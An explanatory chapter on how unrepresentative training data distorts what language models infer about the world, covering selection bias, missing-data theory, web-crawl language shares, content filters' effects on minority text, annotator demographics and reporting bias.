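# What AI Models Infer About the World from Narrow and Unrepresentative Data

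## When does a partial view of the world mislead a learner?

A large language model learns to produce text from an enormous collection of existing text, which is the source of nearly everything it can report about people and places. This collection is lopsided because some countries, languages and professions have far more writing that web crawlers can reach than others do. A model's observational window is the part of the world its training data records, and users routinely ask about things outside it. Statisticians developed much of the relevant theory decades ago for surveys with missing answers, but most measurements of language models date from the last few years. Training an existing model further on a small set of narrow examples can cause a related problem, in which its answers shift on subjects the examples didn't cover.

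*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compares four models' estimates of social norms with a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 150 everyday scenarios, such as arguing at a party. Given the name of a society and a scenario, GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had to estimate the average rating people there would give it, from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). The models' estimates differed between societies less than half as much as the survey ratings did. The models were also poor at identifying the strict societies: the correlation with the survey, taken scenario by scenario, averaged between 0.23 and 0.33. Algeria and Saudi Arabia can be compared directly because respondents in both countries filled in the same Arabic questionnaire.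 None of the four models recovered the difference between the two, whether the prompt was in English or in Arabic.

An earlier study of the United States, which Eriksson and colleagues cite, found models more accurate about everyday norms than most human participants, so models are not bad at manners in general. The survey's respondents were volunteers, and about 70% of them were students, which could have skewed the results. But the students' averages almost matched the full sample's, and asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely helped. The study can't show whether the models lack the information or the prompts fail to draw it out.

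### What training rewards

Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest, they cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjust the model's internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to whichever token actually comes next. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the quantity to maximise as

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\sum_t \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

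where $D$ is the training text, $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. The result is a base model, which continues any text put in front of it. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, gives an idea of the scale. Its pretraining data mixes web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual material, including about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text. A further 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully curated text follow.

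Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers train it on example answers and often reward it for responses that people prefer or that score well on automatic checks. Finetuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, and anyone with access to the model can do it.

For present purposes the important thing about pretraining is what a perfect score would look like. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) treats pretraining as density estimation, the statistical task of approximating a probability distribution from samples. The best possible base model, on this account, is one whose distribution equals that of the training text. So the target is the text, and the text relates to the world like this:

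$$p_{\text{train}}(x) \propto p_{\text{world}}(x)\, s(x)$$

Here $x$ is a fact, a person or an opinion, $p_{\text{world}}(x)$ is how common it is in the world, and $s(x)$ is the selection function, the probability that $x$ ends up in the training data. The sign $\propto$ means that the right-hand side must be rescaled to add up to one. Only differences in $s$ distort the picture. If $s$ is the same for everything, it cancels in the rescaling, and even a tiny corpus gives an undistorted (though noisy) picture. *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks* (2022) expresses the same idea in the notation of causal inference. A model that should learn $P(Y \mid X)$ learns $P(Y \mid X, S)$ instead, where $S$ marks inclusion in the dataset.

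### Why more text does not help by itself

Even a corpus of trillions of tokens gives only a partial view of the world. An anonymous reviewer of *Changing the World by Changing the Data* (2021) argued that the training sets of the day were so large that they were the whole data universe and no longer a sample. The paper replies that nobody collects all human speech and writing, nobody should, and anything less is a sample. Access to technology is unequal, and platforms such as Facebook keep much of their text closed to the public.

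Survey statistics can put a number on the reviewer's mistake. In 2018 the statistician Meng, in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, worked with an exact expression for the error of a simple sample average:

$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

The fraction of the population in the sample is $f$, and $\sigma$ is how much the answers vary. The term $\rho$ is the correlation, across the whole population, between being in the sample and giving a particular answer. As *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains, $\rho$ is the only one of these that an analyst can influence, and drawing names by lottery pushes it towards zero. In a large population, even a very small $\rho$ makes a sample much less accurate. Meng, who summarised the problem as "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves", considered reports from 1% of eligible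 US voters, about 2.3 million people, on whether they backed Donald Trump. A correlation of roughly 0.005 was enough to make that sample only as accurate as a true random sample of about 400.

During the pandemic, a very large vaccination survey run through Facebook gave a more biased estimate of the US first-dose rate than a small random survey did. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) describes this result and adds that such surveys may still be useful for comparing groups or tracking changes over time. The figure of 400 doesn't carry over to language models, because they do far more than average their inputs. But extra text that passes through the same selection function still makes the estimate of $p_{\text{train}}$ more precise without changing the gap between $p_{\text{train}}$ and $p_{\text{world}}$.

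A low prediction error is weaker evidence that a model has an accurate view of the world than it seems, because developers measure it on held-out text that was selected in the same way as the training text. A model that matched a skewed corpus exactly would score perfectly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also stresses that the training objective rewards likelihood and has no separate term for truth.

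A model might learn the truth despite errors in its data if the errors are scattered, because the facts agree with each other. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this on a small scale by training models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that copied these frequencies would give the correct solution a probability of 50%, with the other 50% shared among all the possible wrong ones. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment (86 million parameters, tiny by current standards) gave the correct solution 59%, while smaller models showed no preference for it. When the errors all followed from one consistent false rule, the correct solution never got above 49% at any of these sizes. The pattern has exceptions, since models slightly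 preferred the correct solution to a different single-rule error that spoiled only one step of the derivation. Mathematical problems are very different from public opinion, but selection usually produces consistent errors, because if the same people are always absent, very little in the text contradicts the impression that the others leave.

A fair sample doesn't guarantee understanding either. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on simulated planetary orbits until it could accurately predict the paths of planets, even in solar systems that weren't in its training data. They then finetuned it on a small dataset to output the force on a planet. The forces it produced implied a nonsensical law of gravity, and the law differed between slices of the data. The model had learned shortcuts that predict paths well but don't help with other tasks,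 even though the orbit data wasn't partial in this chapter's sense.

### Wrong proportions, self-selected answers and silence

Missing-data theory classifies selection functions by what determines the chance that a case is missing. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* gives the textbook definitions. Data are missing completely at random if every case has the same chance of being absent. They are missing at random if the chance depends only on things the analyst can see, such as a respondent's recorded age. They are missing not at random if the chance depends on the unseen answer even after accounting for what the analyst can see. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, complain that even statisticians use these terms inconsistently. The terms grew out of Rubin's (1976) *Inference and Missing Data*, which showed that analysts using likelihood-based or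 Bayesian methods can safely ignore the missingness process when the data are missing at random and the process has no parameters tied to the quantity of interest.

For text, these distinctions separate problems of very different severity. Suppose group A is 80% of a population, and 30% of its members approve of some practice. Group B is the other 20%, and 70% of its members approve. The true approval rate is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 70% = 38%. Now suppose that A writes only 20% of the text and B writes 80%, and that within each group people who approve post three times as often as people who don't.

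| | Group A | Group B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Approval among people | 30% | 70% | 38% |
| Share of text | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| Approval in the text | 56.25% | 87.5% | 81.25% |
| Approval after correcting group shares | 56.25% | 87.5% | 62.5% |

In group A, 30 of every 100 people approve, and each of them posts three times for every post by one of the other 70. Approving posts therefore number 90 out of 160, or 56.25%. The same calculation for group B gives 210 out of 240, or 87.5%. Weighting the two groups by their shares of the text gives an overall approval rate of 81%.

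Part of the error comes from wrong proportions, because the group that writes most also approves most. If that were the only fault, the text would show 62% approval, and restoring the groups to their true shares would recover 38% exactly. Reweighting relies on this logic, and so does silicon sampling, a method from *Out of One, Many* (2022). The paper had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer as respondents drawn from a representative American survey, so the mix of people was right even though the training text was unrepresentative. The paper says explicitly that this works only if the model gets the answers right within each kind of person.

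In the example, correcting the group shares still gives 62.5%. The remaining error arises because people's opinions affect whether they post, which makes the data missing not at random. *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling* (Cerina and Duch, 2023) puts online samples in general in this category.

The text contains no trace of this distortion. Imagine another world in which 56.25% of A and 87.5% of B actually approve, and everybody within a group posts at the same rate. With the same split of text between the groups, that world produces identical text, so no learner could tell the two worlds apart from the posts alone, however many it had. Someone who learned from elsewhere that approvers post three times as often could divide the number of approving posts by three and get back to 38%. Wrong proportions can be just as hard to correct in practice, because the correction requires knowing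 which group wrote what, and web pages are seldom labeled with the author's age, income or religion.

A support gap, where $s(x)$ is zero, is worse still. The example would have one if a tenth of the enlarged population belonged to a group C, whose members never write and whom no one else writes about. Even a learner that had everything right about A and B could place overall approval only somewhere between 34% and 44%, depending on what C thinks. Reweighting can't help because there are no data on C to reweight. *A Bayesian algorithm for sample selection bias correction* (2022) illustrates this with a sample of tweets restricted to those with a negative sentiment score. The sample represented negative tweets perfectly but held no information about positive ones, so any estimate for the whole had to rely on prior assumptions.

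A model asked about such a group still answers by extrapolating from the people it has data on, so its accuracy depends on whether what holds for them holds elsewhere. Sometimes it does. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) tested how well four models could estimate people's guesses, in 125 countries, about the share of their compatriots who would give 1% of their income to fight climate change. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most accurate, was off by 7.6 percentage points on average when it had only the country's name, and by about 5 when it also had the share of people actually willing to give. The second error matches that of a regression fitted to the survey itself. People in most places seem to guess at others' willingness from their own, and to guess low, in much the same way.

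Models predicted life satisfaction less well. In *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) gave four older models the survey profiles of 64,000 people in 64 countries. In the survey, satisfaction rises more steeply with income in less developed countries than in richer ones, but the models applied nearly the same slope to both. They also placed Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe only modestly below average, although these countries had the lowest scores after adjustment for personal circumstances. In both studies, errors were larger for countries with less internet use. Sparse training data from those countries would produce this pattern, but neither team had access to the training data to check, and poor countries differ from rich ones in more than their web presence.

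### Allowing for how the sample arose

A skewed sample misleads a learner only if the learner fails to allow for how the sample was selected. A doctor who spends all day in a hospital doesn't conclude that most people are ill, because the doctor knows how patients come to be there. A language model could in principle make the same kind of allowance, since its training text includes census tables, opinion polls and articles about who uses which website. The same model could learn both something close to the population figure, which it needs to predict the next number in a poll report, and a forum's own skewed mix of posts, which it needs to predict the next post there.

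There is some evidence that models hold the two separately. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested three pairs of open models, each a base model and its post-trained version, on 59 economic questions from a survey of Americans. In one task, the models answered as individual respondents and the researchers pooled the answers. In the other, the models directly estimated what percentage of people chose each option. Base models were better at playing respondents in every comparison, while post-trained models were generally better at estimating percentages. Claude Opus 4.6, which took only the estimation task, misplaced about 14% of the probability on average, compared with 27% for a guess that gives every option an equal share. So a model's typical answers can be a poor guide to what it can estimate about a population.

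To allow for a source's partial view, a model needs some idea of where a text came from, and ordinary pretraining discards that information. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of how models handle untrustworthy sources, points out that documents arrive mixed together and without metadata, which leaves a model mostly style to go on. Developers could change this with little extra work. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that putting each document's web address in front of it during most of training improved the resulting models. Scrambled addresses worked too, which suggests that the benefit comes from grouping documents by source. But grouping posts by source doesn't by itself tell a model which people never post there.

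Medicine offers a more direct test of whether models reason about missing information. Doctors order certain blood tests only when they suspect something serious, so a missing result is informative. *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness* (Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi, 2025) asked models to predict deaths among 500 coronary-care patients from their laboratory results. By default, the models made no use of which tests were missing, even when the prompt listed them as not measured. They could adjust their estimates once the instructions explained how to treat missing results. The study covers only one hospital task, and the information was in the prompt, not in pretraining data, but it suggests that models can reason about missing information and don't do so without instruction.

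### Facts, value estimates and default values

The discussion so far has assumed that there is a true figure the model could get wrong. There is one for facts, such as the population of Algeria, and for value estimates, which are a model's answers about what some other group of people values. A good survey can check whether a value estimate is right. In the example, 38% is the correct value estimate for that population.

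A model's default values are the ones it expresses when a user asks for its own answer and names no person or country. Eriksson and colleagues also gave the models their 150 scenarios with no society named. In three of the four models, the ratings came closest to the same model's estimates for the United States, and in the fourth the United States was second closest. But in a comparison with the ratings that people actually gave, the United States ranked somewhere between 4th and 24th closest of the 90 societies. The defaults therefore resemble the models' partly wrong picture of Americans, and the survey doesn't quite support the claim that the models default to American norms.

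The selection formula can't determine whether those defaults are mistaken, because it isn't clear what should stand in for $p_{\text{world}}$. Candidates include the views of the average person alive, the views of the average person in the user's country, and the views people would reach after long reflection, and these differ. A model that knows 38% of people approve of the practice can't conclude from that figure whether it should approve, and the same would be true if the figure were 81%.

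Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that AI models cannot be fully neutral. The midpoint between left and right is itself a political position, and declining to answer tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Even the ideal of neutrality favours tolerance and civility. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) notes that the philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect, held that they could not all be satisfied together, and thought neutrality of effect impossible. Fisher and colleagues draw on another philosopher, Joseph Raz, for whom neutrality can be a matter of degree, and list eight ways to approximate it. Each has a drawback. For a model to present every reasonable view, for instance, somebody must decide which views are reasonable.

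A developer can choose a standard for default responses and measure a model against it. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, 2026) counts a response as neutral if it wins as much approval as possible from groups with opposing views while keeping their approval balanced. Using 208,152 ratings from 7,434 people, Stray found that the default responses of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama leaned liberal and Grok's did not. Others can check this result, and a developer could train towards the standard. But someone still has to choose the groups and decide that default answers should aim for balanced approval. A developer who wanted a model's defaults to match world opinion, or the opinion of its users in one country, would judge the same responses differently.

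## Whose writing ends up in the training data?

The selection function $s(x)$ combines several separate steps. Somebody has to write a text and put it online, a crawler has to fetch it, software has to recognise its language, and filters have to let it through:

$$s(x) = P(\text{online}) \times P(\text{crawled} \mid \text{online}) \times P(\text{recognised} \mid \text{crawled}) \times P(\text{kept} \mid \text{recognised})$$

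Because the chances multiply, modest losses at each step produce a large loss overall. If a community's texts had 80% of the average chance at each of these four steps, their chance of reaching the corpus would be only 41% of the average. Developers then give some sources more weight than others, and for post-training they use a much smaller group of people to write and rate example answers.

### Who writes, and what the crawler fetches

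Most developers start from Common Crawl, an archive that publishes monthly snapshots of roughly two to three billion web addresses each, according to *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026). *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao et al., 2026) points out that the archive isn't a random sample of the internet. The crawler works outward from a list of addresses that began as a crowdsourced collection in 2008, and it collects many wikis, news sites and blogs. An active minority of users writes most of the web's content, and educated people in rich Western democracies are over-represented among them.

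W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) puts it at 41% of pages in one Common Crawl snapshot from the same year, and lists page shares and numbers of speakers for 30 languages. The last column below divides each language's page share by its number of speakers.

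| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of pages | Pages per speaker (English = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,500+ | 41.06% | 1 |
| Czech | 10 | 1.15% | 4.2 |
| Japanese | 125 | 5.72% | 1.7 |
| German | 135 | 5.98% | 1.6 |
| Spanish | 560 | 4.66% | 0.3 |
| Indonesian | 200 | 1.10% | 0.2 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1,100 | 4.99% | 0.17 |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65% | 0.06 |
| Tamil | 85 | 0.049% | 0.02 |
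| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010% | 0.005 |

Czech has about four times as many pages per speaker as English, partly because so many people speak English as a second language. Icelandic, with 370,000 speakers, has nearly four times as many pages in total as Tagalog, which has 80 million speakers. Burkert and colleagues explain that the Philippine internet is largely in English, so Filipinos are better represented than the Tagalog figure suggests. The software that counts languages also probably misses some pages in non-Latin scripts. Models tend to translate a language better when its share is larger, with a correlation of 0.86 between translation quality and the logarithm of that share across 29 languages.

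Geography is harder to measure. In Common Crawl's table for 2026, European country domains such as .de and .fr supply 29.7% of pages, Asian ones 8.9%, South American ones 3.0% and African ones 0.6%. But another 45% of pages are on .com and .net addresses, which could belong to people anywhere, so the table can't show how much Africans write online. Common Crawl acknowledges that its data has always been biased towards English and has asked speakers of other languages to help widen its coverage.

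Language models write or edit a growing part of the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24% of crawlable pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had generated or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The estimate comes from running AI detectors on 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots and correcting for the detectors' known error rates. The share was higher in English than in other languages, and it ranged from 11.6% on the most central sites to 27.5% on sites that other sites seldom link to.

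The sites that few others link to belong to small businesses, local organisations and private individuals, including a Swedish rabbit breeder and a Louisville dog-walking service. One might hope to find people there whom the big platforms and newspapers leave out. A dog walker who has a chatbot polish the company's web page still supplies the facts about dog walking in Louisville, so the information isn't necessarily lost. But more and more of the phrasing and filler comes from earlier models, which learned from the same skewed web.

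### Recognising the language

Developers usually start by sorting web pages by language. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tests eight popular language-identification tools on lines of real web text in 109 language varieties, labelled by over eighty volunteers. No tool did well on every kind of text, and the tools were less accurate on web pages than their scores on earlier test sets had implied.

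The tools' own training data is part of the problem. For many smaller languages, the main source of labelled text is religious, especially translations of the Bible. One widely used tool, GlotLID, tends to pick out religious text when it sorts mixed web pages. Sermons in these languages are therefore more likely to be recognised than football forums, and a model trained on the result could overestimate how religious the speakers are. English has a milder version of the problem, because the tools do worse on social media and on non-standard varieties. The benchmark may understate these gaps, because Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used existing tools to help choose its pages, and pages that every tool misses never reached the volunteers. Finding a rare language in a random sample of the web would have taken the volunteers far too long.

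### What quality filters keep

The raw web contains a great deal of spam, boilerplate, abuse and personal information, and hardly anyone argues for training on all of it. Ziems and colleagues cite evidence that filtering produces safer models that perform better and cost less to train. Developers in the DCLM research project chose their filter because models trained on its output scored higher on general benchmarks such as MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. The filter is strict. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the ordinary web pages in the training data of OLMo 2, a family of fully open models, are the top 10% of the DCLM collection by classifier score. That collection had already been cleaned using rules and stripped of duplicates.

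When developers discard this much text, their definition of quality matters a lot. They usually collect documents they trust, train a classifier to distinguish them from random web pages, and keep the pages that most resemble the trusted documents. For GPT-3, OpenAI used Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted at least three times, as the trusted documents. Wikipedia editors and Reddit voters therefore influenced whose web pages OpenAI kept.

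Researchers noticed early that filtering web text removes some groups' writing more than others'. Dodge and colleagues showed in 2021 that the word list used to filter C4, a cleaned version of Common Crawl, disproportionately removed text in African American Language and text by and about minorities. In 2022, Gururangan and colleagues found that classifiers trained on Wikipedia and OpenWebText favour writing from wealthy, educated and urban areas. Lucy and colleagues (2024) used website owners' descriptions of themselves to trace which communities and topics the filters exclude.

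Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, compared the size of these effects. They took five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from Common Crawl and counted how many mentions of named people each of seven filters would remove. Three toxicity classifiers each removed less than 1% of mentions in every group. A list of mostly sexual words removed 2.3% of mentions of Western men and 4.2% of mentions of Western women. "Pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions this list and the other harm filters removed. A quality classifier trained on OpenWebText removed far more, with 44.6% of mentions of Western men and 33.1% of mentions of Western women filtered out.

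On these figures, quality filters decide much more of what ends up in the training data than toxicity filters do, although most public argument is about toxicity filters. Quality filters also do little to remove abuse. The OpenWebText classifier kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of those that other filters had flagged as harmful. A developer who wants both clean prose and less abuse therefore needs two filters, each with its own errors. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that toxicity filtering reduced unsafe output but also lowered benchmark scores.

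### African American Language

African American Language (AAL) is a variety of English with its own consistent grammar, used by many but not all Black Americans. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched for AAL in 12 open corpora with a classifier that earlier researchers had built from tweets. The highest share of documents labelled as AAL was 0.18%, in RedPajama-v2, which is only lightly filtered. The share was 0.007% in the first RedPajama and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which is restricted to educational pages.

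C4 exists with and without its word-list filter, so comparing the two versions shows the filter's effect. The filter removed roughly 8% of all documents (from about 395 million to 365 million), but 37% of those labelled as African American Language (from 447,032 to 280,604).

Three native speakers of AAL then read 1,054 of the C4 texts that the classifier had picked out. Even in the best-performing range of classifier scores, they found identifiable features of AAL in only 45% of texts. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. Among texts from the filtered version of C4 that did have these features, the readers thought 51% were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating AAL on social media. About 12% of the documents labelled as AAL in the filtered version overlapped substantially with hip hop lyrics. So a model trained on C4 learns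 AAL largely from songs, marketing and junk, and little from ordinary conversation among people who speak it.

Deas and colleagues also tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality. They compared each filter's average scores for web texts that the classifier rated very likely to be AAL and for an equal number that it rated very likely to be White Mainstream English. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the AAL texts lower scores, making those texts more likely to be removed. Oddly, two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of good writing.

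The result of 13 out of 16 is less reliable than it looks. The AAL texts all had a classifier probability of at least 0.8. In C4, the native speakers judged only 23% to 31% of the texts in that range to be genuine, the lowest share of any range. If RedPajama-v2, the source of the test texts, is similar, the filters may have been marking down lists of search terms, as they are designed to do. The AAL texts were also shorter on average. A second test used texts from known sources of AAL, such as transcripts of conversations, tweets and lyrics, but compared them only with each other. Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep the transcripts. Such transcripts are rare online, and Deas and colleagues suspect that how much AAL a corpus contains depends more on the choice of sources than on the filters.

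### Word lists, classifiers and mentions of minorities

A more recent audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), examines which groups' names and labels trigger the filters. The researchers searched 102,727 English documents from a 2024 Common Crawl snapshot for sentences that mention a person's gender or region of origin. They found these sentences by using lists of terms and by looking up named people in Wikidata, a public database.

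They ran four pretraining filters on the sentences. HateBase is a list of slurs, and Shutterstock is the list of sexual words that C4's developers used. The other two are classifiers. One comes from the open corpus Dolma, and the other is HateBERT, which was trained on data from Reddit communities banned for abuse. The team also ran three guardrails, which are models that check users' messages and chatbots' answers once a system is in use. Guardrails don't change the training data, but they can suppress the same subjects again. The table shows the percentage of sentences each filter and guardrail flagged.

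| System | Type | Cisgender mentions | Transgender mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock | Filter | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| HateBase | Filter | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Dolma | Filter | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| HateBERT | Filter | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama-Guard | Guardrail | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | Guardrail | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | Guardrail | 43.6% | 68.3% |

Four of the seven systems flagged mentions of transgender people 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as mentions of cisgender people. Only one of the four, the Shutterstock list, is a pretraining filter. It removes any sentence containing a listed word, regardless of context. It flagged more mentions of women (61.4%) than of men (47.3%). The highest rates were for Central Americans, at 99.3% for Shutterstock and 95.9% for Llama-Guard, although Dolma's classifier flagged 8.1% of the same sentences.

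Stranisci and colleagues write that they calculated these percentages only on sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged. A group can therefore have a high rate on one filter simply because the others seldom flag it, which may be what happened with Central Americans. The table doesn't quite match this description. If every sentence had at least one flag, the four filters' rates for each group would add up to at least 100%, but for cisgender mentions they add up to 77%. The differences between groups are probably real, at least for the Shutterstock list, but we can't tell from these figures how often a filter removes a mention of a transgender person from the web at large.

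Two linguistics students also judged whether they would remove 500 of the sentences, weighing the harm of keeping each one against the harm of losing it. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. One sentence that Dolma's classifier had flagged described how doctors examine warts. But the students also wanted to remove some sentences that every filter had passed, such as advertisements that sexualise women of a particular race.

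The audit used only two annotators, and their agreement was moderate after correcting for chance (a kappa of 0.46). The team also over-sampled sentences on which the systems disagreed, so 88.5% isn't the filters' general error rate. The most important limitation is that the sentences are about these groups but weren't necessarily written by their members. A hostile column about transgender people counts as a mention, but a transgender author's recipe blog doesn't. The audit therefore measures which subjects the filters make less common in the data, but not whose writing they remove.

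### Duplicates and weights

Popular pages appear many times on the web. Ziems and colleagues note that over half the documents in some well-known training mixes have at least one duplicate. Removing the copies takes away an advantage from the most republished sources, such as news agencies and spammers. But it leaves in place differently worded pages that express the same opinion, so an active minority keeps most of its advantage. Removing copies also discards a sign of how widely people share a text.

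Developers then decide how much of each source to use. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) reports that web pages make up 81% of the tokens in Dolma 1.6 and code makes up 13%. Reddit supplies 2.9%, scientific papers 2.3%, books 0.2%, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together 0.1%. Reddit thus supplies almost thirty times as many tokens as Wikipedia and Wikibooks, although Wikipedia has more influence than its size suggests because it serves as a model of good writing. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media make up a similarly small share of the English web corpus FineWeb, at 0.2% to 0.4% of pages.

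Such weights can change quickly when a website changes its terms. Reddit changed its terms in 2023, and *FlexOlmo* (2025) reports that the Reddit data in Dolma is no longer freely available for download. Reddit is not among the seven sources in OLMo 2's pretraining mix, though Reddit pages could still appear in the general web crawl.

Small collections may also be left out because of their size. *Olmo 3* (2025) limits pretraining to sources that can supply enough tokens to make a difference among trillions, with a preference for saving small, valuable sources for a later stage of training. This is sensible engineering, but it means that an archive of oral histories from one region, for example, would probably not get into pretraining, however well it filled a gap.

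### The people who write and rate the answers

Pretraining draws on millions of authors, most of whom never agreed to take part, while post-training can depend on a few dozen people. Ziems and colleagues report that Peking University hired 28 annotators for its safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, and that Anthropic trained a small group of contractors for its early dataset of helpful and harmless answers. These people are not a sample of a model's users, though how strongly they shape its values is a separate question.

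Larger projects have their own skews. OpenAssistant, which the German non-profit LAION started in 2022, attracted more than 13,000 volunteers working in 35 languages. Half of the data was in English, 89% of the annotators identified as male, and their median age was 26. Two other projects recruited more deliberately. PRISM, from the University of Oxford, hired online workers from 33 under-represented countries, and Meta's Community Alignment dataset has about 15,000 participants from five countries. But paid survey platforms operate in only part of the world and reach only people who sign up.

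Example answers come from a narrow set of places too, since more than half of the organisations that develop instruction datasets are in the United States or China. On Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such data, English-only datasets make up 57.4% of the total volume and Arabic ones 0.2%, according to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026). Arabic's share is even lower there than in Common Crawl. Developers also increasingly have a model write or rate the answers, as Stanford researchers did when they trained Alpaca on output from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. This saves a lot of human labour, but what counts as a good answer then depends on the earlier model and on whoever wrote its instructions.

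Ziems and colleagues do not report the educational background of any of these groups. They also do not report the number or nationalities of the raters behind current commercial models.

### What developers disclose

*From Tokens To Agents* (2026) sorts developers by how much they reveal about their training data. Developers of proprietary models usually share basic facts, such as the data's cutoff date, total size or main sources, but keep its detailed composition private. Others let anyone download the finished model but don't release the data. Only a few projects, such as OLMo, publish both.

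Filters are especially poorly documented. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports and found no description of how developers filtered harmful content for GPT-4, Claude, Grok-2 or DeepSeek-V3. Google's report on Gemini said only that developers "perform safety filtering to remove harmful content based on our policies". Developers were more open a few years earlier, around the time of C4. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because data recipes are commercially valuable and a published blocklist is easier to evade. But developers could still report how often their filters remove text by or about different groups. Deas and colleagues couldn't examine the data behind GPT-4o or Llama 3, so they included open corpora meant to imitate commercial ones.

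## What facts about the world does skewed text distort?

Even if everyone wrote equally often and nothing was filtered out, text would still give a distorted picture of the world, because people leave out what their readers already know. Someone describing a new neighbour might mention that he has one leg, but almost nobody would mention that he has two. A learner that counted such descriptions would infer that most men have one leg. People who leave out the obvious are following what the philosopher Paul Grice called the maxim of quantity, that speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Researchers use the term "reporting bias" for the resulting mismatch between how often people mention something and how often it happens.

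### What everyone knows and nobody writes

Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million times. Descriptions of people used "was late" about 15 times as often as "was on time". Phrases such as "my eyes" outnumbered phrases such as "my spleen" by almost 400 to one, although nearly everybody has eyes and a spleen. For traffic accidents, Gordon and Van Durme could compare the text with official American figures.

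| | US crashes in 2006 | Miles travelled per crash | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 387,562 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 122,209 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 83 | 79,746,988 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The last column, which divides mentions by crashes, is in effect a rough selection function for accidents. It is rough because the web text also covers other years and countries. A plane crash can kill hundreds of people, so it makes sense that people write about it more. But anyone who judged danger by counting mentions would think planes crash more often than motorcycles, when motorcycles crash about 650 times as often per mile.

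Cyc, an early and long-running AI project to give computers common sense, once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because all the people it had on file from that time were famous.

Text does contain a lot of this missing knowledge indirectly. As Gordon and Van Durme point out, "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" suggests that dropped glasses usually do. A program that counts statements can't use such hints, but a language model is trained to predict the words after "but it didn't", which rewards learning what normally happens to dropped glasses.

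Early language models only partly corrected for the bias in their training text. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that models estimated the frequency of common but seldom mentioned things more accurately than counts from the text did. However, the models also overestimated the frequency of very rare things, sometimes by more than those counts did. One test asked for the missing colour in a sentence about a tasty banana. This is hard because "green banana" is a more common phrase than "yellow banana". The answer key came from phrases in Wikipedia, which has the same bias, so Paik and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, asked people for the typical colours of objects instead.

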